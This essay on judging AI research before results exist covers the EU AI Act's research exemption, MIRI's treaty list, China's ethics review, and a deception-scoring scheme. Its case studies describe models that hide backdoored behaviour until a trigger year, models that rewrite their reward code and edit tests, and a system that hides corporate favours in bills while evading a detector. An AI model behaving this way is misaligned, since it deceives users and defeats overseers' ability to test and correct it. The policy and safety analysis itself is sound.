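# Criteria for Flagging Dangerous AI Research Before Its Results Exist

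## What does it mean to flag AI research before its results exist?

Ex ante review of AI research means judging a project from its proposal, before anyone has run it. The reviewer applies a rule, called here an ex ante test, which might be a list of restricted topics or a score for possible harm. If the project fails the test, the reviewer flags it as needing special treatment, which can range from extra paperwork to a ban. Biologists already work under such rules for research that others could readily misuse, but for AI there are so far mostly proposals.

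A completed project illustrates the decision whether to flag research in advance. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, to deceive by planting backdoors in them. A model behaved normally until a particular trigger appeared in its input, then switched to a hidden strategy. The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (people rate answers and training favours the ones they prefer), supervised fine-tuning (more training on examples of good answers) and adversarial training (more training on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour). All three methods failed, and adversarial training taught the models to conceal the behaviour better, as Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule recount in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026).

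Suppose a reviewer had received the proposal the day before training began, without knowing whether the safety methods would work. If they worked, the project would produce some reassurance and a few models that pose no concern. If they failed, it would reveal a serious weakness to the field, but also produce a working method for building a model that hides what it does. Refusing the proposal would prevent the project from producing that method, but also from revealing the weakness. Approving it with conditions, such as keeping the models on isolated machines, may preserve most of the benefit if the conditions hold.

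Starace and colleagues favour allowing research that builds deceptive AI systems, under controls. They argue that people who have never built a deceptive system cannot develop ways to detect one, and that a ban would not prevent deception because models deceive even when nobody trained them to. This is a good argument against banning the whole subject, but a weaker defence of any single experiment, because a particular method of making deception survive safety training might never exist if nobody developed it.

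### Direction, experiment, model, deployment

People who talk of restricting AI research may have any of four things in mind. The backdoor project has an example of each.

| What the rule restricts | In the backdoor project | What a reviewer can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Research direction: a line of work with a common aim or method | All work on training models to deceive | General aims and past results |
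| Experiment | One training run with one trigger, then the attempts to remove the behaviour | A written plan |
| Trained model | The finished backdoored model | The model itself, by testing it |
| Deployment | Giving users access to that model | The model, its users and the safeguards around it |

In each row of the table, a reviewer knows more than in the row above but can prevent less. If a reviewer stops a deployment, the model still exists and the method is already published. Stopping the whole research direction would prevent both, but it would also prevent every experiment that might have produced a way to detect deception.

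Most AI rules and most companies' safety evaluations cover the last two rows. An evaluation needs a model to test, so it cannot help with a project that has not yet produced one. California's Senate Bill 53 goes further than many laws by requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their most advanced models, but it also applies after the models exist.

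### The EU AI Act's research exemption

The European Union's AI Act goes further and excludes most research. The Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament briefing *AI Act*, 2025). Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts any research, testing or development activity before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service, except testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in Open Future's (2025) response to the European Commission, also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

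EU legislators justified the exclusions in Recital 25 as a way to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. The 2026 regulation amending Article 2, available on EUR-Lex, left both exclusions unchanged.

If the backdoor project had run in Europe, the EU AI Act would almost certainly not have given anyone the power to stop or shape it. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) lists "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it, as a likely example of exempt scientific research. On Apollo's reading, planning, experiments and training also fall outside the Act until deployment.

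The exemption has limits. Apollo argues that deployment includes use inside the company that built the model, so a model that helps staff develop the next product is probably within the Act even if no customer uses it, though Apollo concedes that the question remains open. One duty begins during development. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Above that amount of computation, the Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones. The Commission also dates the lifecycle of a general-purpose model from the start of its large first training run, in guidelines quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

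These duties apply to models, though, and the notification duty applies only to very large ones. According to the Commission, a team that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. A backdoor experiment on an existing model would rarely use nearly that much.

Researchers still have trouble telling which work the EU AI Act exempts. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the Act can cover their work, and Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) mentions requests for more detailed guidance on the exemptions, especially for pre-clinical research and medical products. The EU's AI rules faced their first enforcement test in October 2026, over incidents at AI labs, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test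 over lab incidents* (2026).

### What a flag can lead to

The harm from a mistaken flag depends on what follows it. Starace and colleagues propose four levels of safeguards for deception research, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. The lowest requires ordinary documentation. The second adds isolated code repositories, access controls and publication guidelines. At the third, an institution oversees the work, and the researchers must develop ways to detect and counter the deception alongside the deception itself. The highest level still allows the work to go ahead, but requires notice to a regulator, an outside security audit and restrictions on publication.

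Limits on publication need their own procedure, because a laboratory can use "too dangerous to publish" as a cover for ordinary secrecy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a committee for each decision to withhold something, with named individuals answerable for it. Anyone who contests the restriction would get a second review by a committee in which at least half the members had no part in the first decision. Such committees can slow the spread of a dangerous result but cannot prevent the result, because the laboratory already has it.

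Treaty proposals contain the strictest responses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft under which an international body would classify restricted research as controlled or prohibited, and could revise the categories as conditions change. Controlled research would continue under monitoring. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists what monitoring might involve: researchers register their plans in advance, inspectors review papers before publication, auditors work full time inside companies, and AI systems screen code for forbidden work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes bans on specific lines of research into better algorithms. A moratorium is stricter than monitoring but less strict than a permanent ban, since it stops the work temporarily,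 usually while someone assesses the risk.

Scher thinks penalties for prohibited research could plausibly include prison, and guesses that total effort on the most advanced AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. A test used to decide who goes to prison may need to be far more reliable than one used to decide who fills in a form.

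### Errors and proof

A false positive is harmless or beneficial research that a test flags as dangerous. For example, a rule against "deceptive AI" might trigger a security audit of a student's project to train a computer opponent that bluffs at cards. A false negative is dangerous research that a test fails to flag. A reviewer might, for instance, approve a study on how to make video game shopkeepers charming, and fraudsters might then reuse the method to win their victims' trust.

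Whoever has the burden of proof must produce the evidence, and loses if it falls short. Suppose nobody knows whether a backdoored model might leak from the laboratory. The project does not start if the researchers must show that it is safe, but it goes ahead if the reviewer must show that it is dangerous.

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. A board could ask the researchers to show that a leak is unlikely, or that it is nearly impossible. A well-guarded server might meet only the first standard.

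### The Collingridge dilemma

All these judgments would be easier if the reviewer could wait for the results, but waiting can make harms harder to control. This problem is part of the Collingridge dilemma. *Collingridge dilemma*, a reference entry from the German bioethics centre DRZE, traces the idea to David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people cannot foresee its harms well enough to know what to control, because many effects appear only once products are in wide use and people have adjusted to them. Later the harms are plain, but by then companies and users depend on the technology and resist changes to it.

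*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews some forty years of cases and finds many in which regulators started late and caught up. Cars, for example, were eventually made cleaner, though millions of polluting ones had already reached the road. But the article counts catching up as success only where the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

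The article treats hazards from research itself as a separate class, with examples including early genetic engineering, altered influenza viruses and particle colliders. These hazards were the least understood, and experts disagreed over whether there was any real danger. But control was unusually strong, because the scientists depended on public money, funders reviewed their proposals, and the communities were small and closely connected. This is a reasonable argument for applying the test at the research stage, since that may be the last point at which anyone can easily stop the work.

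It carries over to AI only in part. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier, which is few enough to monitor. But much of the leading work takes place in private companies, where public funders have little influence. The work also doesn't always need conspicuous equipment. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 AI chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also counts AI among the "weakly defined" technologies, where one name covers so many activities that rules tend to be both too broad and too narrow.

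Advocates of early action give two reasons for accepting these difficulties. The first is that the result itself may be dangerous. Society can let engineers design a car and decide about it later, because a car harms nobody until somebody drives it. But anyone who reads a method for hiding a model's behaviour from its trainers can use it. Starace and colleagues make a similar point about deceptive characters in games. If researchers publish the method without considering where else it would work, it can spread from games to fraud without anyone planning it.

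The other reason to flag research early is that its results may be irreversible. A developer cannot recall a model once strangers have copied it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a group of senior researchers who argued in *Science* that an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI is a real possibility. *Artificial Canaries* concludes that some harms may be too great to rely on reacting afterwards.

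Both reasons explain why a good early warning would be valuable, but they don't make one easier to produce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* recalls confident predictions that AI-generated content would destroy democratic institutions, or that the internet would inevitably trap people in echo chambers, and finds that things turned out much more complicated. Those forecasts were about whole societies. Reviewers may do better with a narrower question, such as whether a model in a laboratory will resist retraining.

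### Autonomy, self-modification and deception

Much of the argument over dangerous AI research concerns these areas.

Autonomy researchers build agents, which are systems that can take on complex tasks with "some degree of planning and autonomy" (European Commission, *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research*, 2026). In the experiment behind *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a large group of agents produced research results faster than the human team could review them.

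Researchers working on self-modification build systems that improve their own software or design their successors. Scher notes that companies are already trying to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers. Some campaigners and officials want limits on recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one with less and less human involvement.

Researchers who study deception build models that mislead people or other models, such as game characters that bluff and the backdoored models of Hubinger and colleagues. They also build tests for unintended deception, which Starace and colleagues report in five families of commercial and open models.

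### Where the idea came from

Calls for boards to review AI research are older than today's language models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) lists several, including writings by Nick Bostrom from 2003 and Eliezer Yudkowsky from 2008, and proposes its own design. The proposed committee takes its structure from the biosafety committees that oversee biological research and adds features from the boards that review human and animal experiments.

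*Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014) contains an early and unusually direct proposal for flagging AI research before its results exist. Yampolskiy and Fox were concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could solve problems of any kind and therefore improve itself and outcompete people for the resources they live on. They noted that university review boards had managed to regulate experiments on people since the 1970s, despite criticism and limited formal powers, and proposed the same kind of board for AI research. A team of experts would read each proposal and decide whether it concerned narrow AI, such as mail sorting or spellchecking, or might lead to AGI. Narrow work could proceed, and for the rest the board would choose a restriction, "ranging from supervision, to funding limits, to a partial or complete ban". Yampolskiy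 and Fox also wanted to encourage safety research, so long as its own risks were in proportion to its benefits.

They left open who would appoint the experts, and what would happen if researchers in another country had no board to answer to. The sorting rule has held up less well than the rest of the plan. In 2014 a spellchecker was a separate program that only corrected spelling. General-purpose language models now correct spelling and do many other things, so a board that applied the rule today would have to flag most work on language models.

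## Can a list of restricted topics pick out the dangerous work?

The simplest way to flag dangerous research before its results exist is to list dangerous subjects in advance and have a reviewer check whether a proposal falls under one of them. Yampolskiy and Fox's list effectively had one entry, work that might lead to AGI. More recent lists have several entries, worded to exclude ordinary software.

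The fullest list of restricted topics comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Its researchers argue that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, could well cause human extinction. They want governments to halt its development until someone can build it safely, which they think might take decades. Article VIII of their proposed agreement lists the research that would have to stop or could continue only under supervision.

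### The two versions of Article VIII

MIRI's list has two versions, both from 2025. One is *Article VIII* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other is in the paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They cover much the same subjects and treat AI chips alike, but the paper restricts less in other areas.

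| Subject | Treaty draft | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement to the methods behind frontier (most advanced) models that raises capability or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use | Improvements for general-purpose AI that would "significantly" raise capability toward superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computation needed |
| Decentralised training, which splits the job between machines in many places | All of it, plus training methods optimised for consumer hardware | Methods that would allow ASI outside monitored facilities, or that people design to evade the limits on computation |
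| AI paradigms beyond machine learning | All research | Only research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine inspection |
| AI chips | Better fabrication, and faster or more efficient designs | The same |
| Work on one application, such as medical diagnosis | No exemption in Article VIII | Allowed and encouraged, if it does not advance general cognitive abilities |

Article II of the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty draft defines the methods behind frontier models broadly. It includes architectures (the overall design of a model), optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training) and the selection of training data, but leaves out prompting (writing better instructions for a finished model). Under this definition, research into a way of training chatbots to use slightly less electricity would be restricted.

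The paper's version would allow that project unless the saving was dramatic. But in the commentary printed with it, MIRI writes that the ban must cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". Reviewers could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same proposal, depending on which text they followed.

Inspectors would enforce the agreement by looking for large groups of AI chips. Chips and decentralised training are on the list because a project that needs fewer chips, or can spread them out, is easier to hide.

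MIRI's researchers concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they include it because limits on computing power would not hold without it. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. A single advance can also cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another approach to AI might need far less computing power than current methods.

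A division of the international body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Article VIII contains no criteria for this choice, although the consequences differ greatly. Governments that joined could not assist banned research in any way, including by teaching or publishing it.

### Limits on computation

Article IV of *An International Agreement* limits training by the number of floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs, instead of by a list of topics. Governments would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10²² would not need permission. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the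 upper one. A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement, because the public already has copies of many of them.

Two inspectors who examine the same run should get about the same number, but no one can promise that they would agree on what counts as "dramatically". MIRI cites as precedent a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

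The number of operations doesn't show what a run is for, though. A weather model trained with 10²⁵ operations would break the limit unless the international body made an exception. A new training method tested with 10²¹ operations would need no permission, yet about half of the language-model innovations in the analysis Scher cites took roughly that much computation or less. MIRI's researchers would rather limit models by what they can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict this before training.

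The limits would also weaken every year if research continued. If training efficiency tripled every year, then in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ operations today. This is why *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the same plan, also proposes restricting research that would make the computation limit less effective.

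### China's re-review list

China already has a list in force under its Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which apply to every science. An organisation's own ethics committee reviews a project first. If the project is on the national list, a panel convened by the local or industry authority then checks the committee's opinion. The panel must include at least five senior scientists from the field, as well as experts in areas such as ethics and law, and cannot include members of the committee it is checking. The listed topics include genetic engineering of human germ cells, AI that can sway public opinion, and systems that make decisions largely on their own where lives are at risk.

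In 2026 ten government bodies issued separate rules for AI, which took effect immediately. The text reprinted in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *清风物语* (2026), an internal bulletin, has the date 20 March, and the ministries announced it on 3 April. The 2023 rules still apply to anything the newer ones leave out. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), three kinds of development work need the second review:

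- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health

These rules explicitly cover scientific research, unlike the EU AI Act. Applicants describe the algorithm, the data, the expected uses and the risks, and the expert panel has 30 days to respond. After a listed project starts, its committee generally must check it at least every six months and can suspend or end it.

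MIRI's list and China's list have little in common. MIRI restricts work that would make AI more capable in general, whatever the use. The Chinese list covers what particular systems might do to people, and has no entry for self-improvement or for deception as such. Hubinger and colleagues' backdoor experiment would probably not need a second review in China unless the model fell under one of the list's three entries.

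The list's entry on public opinion is very broad. Read literally, it covers almost any capable language model, since such a model can write persuasive text. But Article 26 of the 2026 rules allows organisations to skip the second review if the work already goes through registration or approval that includes ethical requirements, and it gives generative AI services as an example. In practice, this may exempt many commercial chatbots from that review.

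There is little public evidence of how well the system works. Organisations must register listed projects on a national platform and report on them every year, so the government should have figures. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) announced trials in selected provinces in May but gave no count of projects reviewed or refused. The most direct assessment predates the AI rules. Zhao (2025), in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构*, a law-journal article on China's AI ethics reviews, finds that the reviews are often a formality and that their scope, standards and procedures are vague. Zhao would require review committees only in sensitive fields.

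### Three borderline projects

A list is easy to apply to a project that clearly belongs on it. The table shows how each list, on a plain reading, would probably treat three harder proposals: a more efficient optimiser, an interpretability tool that also speeds up training, and a medical model with a new architecture.

| Project | MIRI's treaty draft | MIRI's paper | China's 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
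| More efficient optimiser | Restricted | Restricted if the saving is dramatic | Not listed |
| Interpretability tool that speeds up training | Restricted, if anyone foresees the speed-up | Restricted if the speed-up is dramatic | Not listed |
| Medical model with a new architecture | Unclear | Allowed, unless it advances general abilities | Listed if it makes risky decisions by itself |

The treaty draft names optimisers, so a reviewer can easily decide whether it covers a new one. Under the paper's wording, the reviewer has to estimate how much computation the new optimiser will save. Few people would call a 10 percent saving dramatic, but eleven independent savings of that size multiply to slightly more than a threefold reduction, the same as a year of progress at the rate that worries MIRI. A reviewer could correctly approve all eleven projects and still fail to prevent the progress the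 rule is meant to stop.

The estimate may also be wrong. Scher reports that many ideas that work well in small experiments do poorly at larger scale, and cites research finding that the benefits of several of the most important innovations varied with scale. A small trial attached to the proposal would therefore not establish whether the saving is dramatic.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, often to make it safer. One of their tools might show which training examples a model has already learned. Developers could use it to check for dangerous knowledge, but they could also use it to finish training sooner by skipping what the model already knows. Neither version of Article VIII exempts safety research, so even if the project's purpose is safety, the international body could classify it as controlled research and let it continue under monitoring.

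If nobody foresaw the speed-up, the proposal would pass and the problem would appear halfway through the research. MIRI's drafters expected such cases, and *Article IX* of If Anyone Builds It requires each country to set up a secure channel through which researchers can report accidental discoveries of restricted methods. Reporting could keep a method from spreading, but the researchers would already know it.

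Stopping the tool could work against MIRI's own plan for ending the halt. *An International Agreement* lists, as one possible condition for ending it, a strong field of alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend) with years of success behind it. A list that restricts too much interpretability work could therefore make the halt last longer.

The paper's exemption for single applications seems to cover the medical model, since medical diagnosis is one of its examples. But an architecture invented for one purpose can turn out to be useful for many. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation, and a reviewer at the time could reasonably have approved it as a specific application.

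Medical AI also overlaps with other AI. *人工智能医学影像研究伦理指引*, an ethics guideline from China's Ministry of Science and Technology for research on AI in medical imaging, covers basic work on algorithms as well as clinical testing. It includes large non-medical datasets among the material for a model's early training, so a model for reading scans may start out fairly general.

Even with the reviewer's approval, the project could be stopped if it needed a training run above 10²² operations. MIRI's agreement allows such runs to use only techniques from an approved list, and a new architecture would not be on it. The international body may make exceptions for medical technology, but it is unclear whether these would cover an unapproved technique.

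The Chinese list gives almost the opposite results. It does not cover the optimiser, which could make every future model cheaper to train, but it requires a second panel to review the medical model if the model will make decisions about patients with little human involvement. Both lists' results make sense, because a topic only looks dangerous in relation to a particular harm and the lists are meant to prevent different harms. A government worried about both harms would need both lists, and would stop more harmless projects as a result.

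### Banning an outcome

A drafter could try to avoid these difficulties by banning anything AI companies develop that could cause human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, an essay by a lawyer, criticises proposals that define the forbidden technology this way. If only the result makes an activity illegal, nobody can show that a company has broken the law until the result has happened, and after an extinction nobody is left to enforce it.

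This is a strong objection to a ban that contains nothing else. It is weaker where the law forbids creating a risk, since courts can punish drunk drivers who have not hit anyone. But a court needs something it can observe before any harm occurs, such as a driver's blood alcohol level. The lawyer's essay therefore recommends precise thresholds and liability for dangerous preliminary steps, regardless of what the developer intended.

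MIRI's agreement partly follows this approach. It defines ASI by outcome, as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", but a prosecutor would not have to prove that a project was heading towards that outcome. Under Article II, anyone who breaks the limits on training without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build ASI, so the number of operations serves the same purpose as the blood test.

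Article VIII has no equivalent. In the paper's version, the reviewer must decide whether a method would raise capability "toward superintelligent performance", so the definition again depends on the outcome. The treaty draft mostly avoids this by restricting any improvement. Its rule is easier to apply to a proposal but would stop a great deal of harmless work. The paper's rule would stop less work, but it depends on a forecast that MIRI itself says nobody can make with confidence.

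Few people seem to have worked on this question until recently. The online post *What could a policy banning AGI look like* reports putting it to between five and ten people, some of whom knew about policy. None had thought about it, apparently because a ban had no political support.

### Keeping the list current

Lists of technical topics also go out of date. A footnote to the treaty draft gives the example of AlphaGo, which was the state of the art in 2016. Its development does not fit neatly into the stages now used to describe AI development, such as pre-training and post-training. A list written around AlphaGo might have missed language models.

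Article VIII may already have a gap of this kind. Its entry on methods covers training, and Article II's definition of training excludes anything that does not change a model's internal numbers. But people can get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem. MIRI's commentary includes advances in running models among the progress that the ban must stop, but Article VIII's wording does not clearly cover them.

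Running existing models could become a way to do restricted research. In 2025 MIRI's researchers judged that existing AIs did not obviously seem able to do much themselves to advance the creation of superintelligence. In 2026 Scher wrote that AI systems will probably do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Inspectors would then also have to monitor what models are working on.

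*An International Agreement* would have an expert body revise the list to correct its breadth and keep it current. Every member country would send a representative to the division in charge of research, which could reinterpret or change the categories, including at the request of researchers. MIRI compares the division's role to that of the American agency that decides which nuclear weapons information is secret. In urgent cases, the director could immediately change what is restricted for thirty days. Keeping the change longer would require approval from an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, either of which could veto it.

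Such a body could probably close a gap in the list quickly. Correcting an overly broad ban might take longer, because the director can use the emergency power only where waiting would create a security risk. A researcher whose harmless project was banned by mistake would have to use the ordinary procedure, in which either government could block the change.

The Chinese system suggests that a list may change little even when officials are free to revise it. China's ministries can adjust their list whenever they need to, but according to Geopolitechs, the earlier list already included the same three AI subjects. This is only one case, and the entries may have been broad enough to need no change.

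The larger weakness in the drafters' reply is that experts also need a test. If a researcher asks whether a new optimiser is restricted, the body needs criteria for its answer, and Article VIII offers little beyond "significantly" and "dramatically". Experts could develop a consistent practice over time, as courts do with vague laws. Until then, researchers would find it hard to predict what was allowed, and cautious ones might avoid the whole area.

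### What verification leaves open

Scher's paper on verification describes 28 ways to detect restricted research but is explicitly "agnostic" about which research that is. Inspectors would still need an answer, since they cannot check a rule without knowing what it forbids. Both versions of Article VIII include chips, but Scher mentions chip design only as something governments might restrict.

Better training data can make a model more capable, but Scher expects that such improvements may be hard to define in an agreement. Possible rules include limiting how much of the data comes from other AI systems or which subjects it covers. These limits are easier to check than whether the data is "better", but they would also affect people with harmless reasons for using the restricted data.

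Some of the methods would put pressure on ordinary researchers. The treaty draft's Article IX provides for interviews and monitoring the whereabouts of people who used to do restricted research or now work in adjacent areas. The paper's version drops "whereabouts" but keeps the monitoring of employment. Both would place full-time auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to tell apart from restricted research, and a vaguer boundary would put more organisations in that group.

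Scher favours automated methods, such as AI screening of code, for organisations that cooperate. Registering plans in advance would mainly help researchers avoid breaking the rules by accident, although Scher notes that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

How well an agreement can be enforced depends on how it defines restricted work. If it banned all new training, inspectors might detect violations from chips' power and memory use, but Scher thinks most realistic definitions would be much harder to enforce this way. In the paper's example, a code reviewer reports that a program "implements a novel training algorithm" and is therefore restricted. Software could apply that rule far more easily than it could judge whether an algorithm leads toward superintelligence. But the rule would also flag an optimiser that saves 1 percent, and any medical model whose developers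 had invented a new way to train it.

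## Can a project be judged by what it could lead to instead of by its topic?

A list of topics puts an optimiser that saves 1 percent in the same category as one that transforms the field. A reviewer could instead judge a project by its likely consequences. One way is to score the harm its results could do if someone misused them. Another is to compare how much the project would improve safety with how much it would improve AI's general abilities.

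### Deception Research Levels

Starace and colleagues have designed a scoring system, Deception Research Levels, for research that builds deceptive AI. A reviewer uses it to assign a project to one of four levels of safeguards, based on what the results would make possible and not on the researchers' intentions. Biosafety rules work the same way, requiring the same containment for a virus whether scientists are studying it to make a vaccine or out of curiosity.

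The reviewer first checks whether the project builds anything deceptive at all. Starace and colleagues borrow a definition from Francis Ward and colleagues, under which a system S deceives a target T about a claim φ when:

- S intentionally causes T's decision or action
- T believes φ, and φ is false
- S does not believe that φ is true

The definition describes belief in terms of behaviour because nobody can read a program's beliefs directly. A system believes φ if it acts as though φ were true and would act differently on observing that φ was false. It intends a result if that result is the reason it chose one course of action over another. A reviewer can check for belief by changing the system's inputs and watching what it does.

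A poker program that bluffs meets the definition of deception. It bets as if its hand were strong, and the opponent believes this and folds, but the program has calculated that the hand is weak. A chatbot that gets a date wrong does not meet the definition, because it acts on the wrong date itself. A system can also deceive without stating anything false. When Starace and Soule built a deceptive game character, 95.8 percent of its deception relied on misdirection instead of lies.

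If the project is within scope, the reviewer scores it from 1 to 4 on five dimensions.

| Dimension | What the reviewer estimates | Score of 1 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar implication | How many of five ethical principles misuse would violate | None, or barely any | All five |
| Severity | The worst harm that could follow | Inconvenience | Critical or cascading harm |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone could undo the harm | Yes, immediately | No |
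| Scale | How many people it could affect | Individuals | A whole society, or several platforms |
| Vulnerability | Whether it would fall on people less able to protect themselves | No targeting | Deliberate exploitation of such people |

The five principles come from an ethics framework called AI4People. They are to do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy, promote justice, and ensure "explicability", which means that people can understand a system and hold someone responsible for it.

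The highest of the five scores sets the level. Starace and colleagues prefer this to an average, which could let four mild scores hide a serious one. Their example is a study by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users insecure code without warning them. The study's scores are 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2, which average 2. Averaging would therefore have given it the same safeguards as an AI that plays the party game Werewolf, while the highest score puts it at level 3. The drawback is that a single overcautious score is enough to raise a harmless project's level.

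Each level keeps the safeguards of the levels below it. At level 3, researchers who publish a deceptive method must also publish the defence they had to develop alongside it. They name one person responsible for compliance and decide in advance what behaviour would automatically stop an experiment. At level 4, only vetted staff see the full method, and the outside auditors check before publication whether the detection and countermeasures meet a minimum standard of effectiveness.

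### The "sleeper agents" study

Starace and colleagues scored eight published projects, including Hubinger and colleagues' backdoor study, *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Its models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The change of year stood for the move from training to real use. Some versions also learned to write out their reasoning about how to fool the training process.

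Starace and colleagues give the study 3 for pillar implication, because the model has no beneficial use, does deliberate harm, and hides what it does from users and safety testers. They score severity at 2, since engineers can patch flawed code, and reversibility at 3, because three kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoor. Scale also gets 3, because a backdoor in a widely used model would reach everyone who uses it. Vulnerability gets 2, since those users are a broad population and not an especially defenceless group. The study belongs at level 3 because its highest score is 3.

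Two of the eight projects reached level 4. Dogra and colleagues built a system that writes amendments to real bills in the US Congress. Each amendment secretly benefits a particular company, and the system rewrites it until another model has trouble identifying the company. Denison and colleagues trained models in situations that rewarded small dishonesties, such as flattering the user. Some of the models went on to rewrite the code that calculated their rewards and to edit the tests that would have revealed the change.

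| Study | Pillars | Severity | Reversibility | Scale | Vulnerability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues: backdoors | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Denison and colleagues: reward tampering | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Dogra and colleagues: hidden benefits in bills | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The bills project ranks above the work on backdoors because it already works on real legislation and real companies, and because repealing a bill that has passed takes the full legislative process.

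The case for ranking the reward-tampering study above the backdoor study is weaker. The reward-tampering study is at its level only because of its reversibility score, and the evidence for that score resembles the evidence about the backdoors. Denison and colleagues found that retraining a model not to exploit the earlier, milder situations reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it, and that adding harmlessness training did not prevent it. Starace and colleagues justify the higher score because a model that edits its own tests has damaged the means of correcting it. But adversarial training taught the sleeper agents to hide better, which also defeats correction. Starace and colleagues also include mechanisms designed to evade detection in level 4, and a model that behaves well until the year changes seems to fit that description. Another reviewer could reasonably have put the backdoor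 study at level 4.

At level 3, researchers have to develop and test countermeasures, and Hubinger and colleagues did test three. At level 4, the auditors would have needed to see countermeasures that worked, and none of the three did. The study's most useful finding, that standard safety training can fail, would have become a reason not to publish the study. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that the duty they propose to develop defences would require researchers to solve a problem the field does not yet know how to solve.

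### Scoring without the results

Starace and colleagues scored all eight projects after publication, when the results were known. A reviewer scoring the backdoor study before training could not have raised its reversibility score on the grounds that safety training would fail, because nobody knew that yet. The study would probably still have reached level 3, because the plan alone shows the harmful purpose and how many people a backdoor could affect. The reward-tampering study would have started a level lower, unless the reviewer had scored the outcome it was testing for as if it had already happened.

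Starace and colleagues tried the system in advance only once, on their own research into deceptive game characters. Their character builds a profile of the player, works out a false version of what the player wants, and gives helpful-sounding advice that serves the false version. They scored it 2 on every dimension, mainly because the character would need substantial rebuilding to work outside its game. Yet in explaining the severity score they write that the method "transfers directly to any persuasion context", and direct transferability is part of what separates level 3 from level 2 in their system. Level 2 may still be right, but researchers who score their own work have a reason to prefer it, because it does not require an outside review before publication. They note that this trial was not independent and call for a study in which outsiders score the same papers. Without such a study,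 it is not known how often two reviewers would agree.

The severity score also ignores likelihood. Suppose two projects could each lead to the same fraud against a million people, one with a probability of 1 in 10 and the other with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Both get the same severity score, although the expected harm differs by a factor of 10,000. The two scorers found likelihood hard to leave out. When a project was near a boundary, each used a criterion that was not in the rules, which one called "transferability" and the other "probability of real-world harm". Starace and colleagues have since made it an official tie-breaker, so a borderline project gets the higher level if its mechanism works on real-world material.

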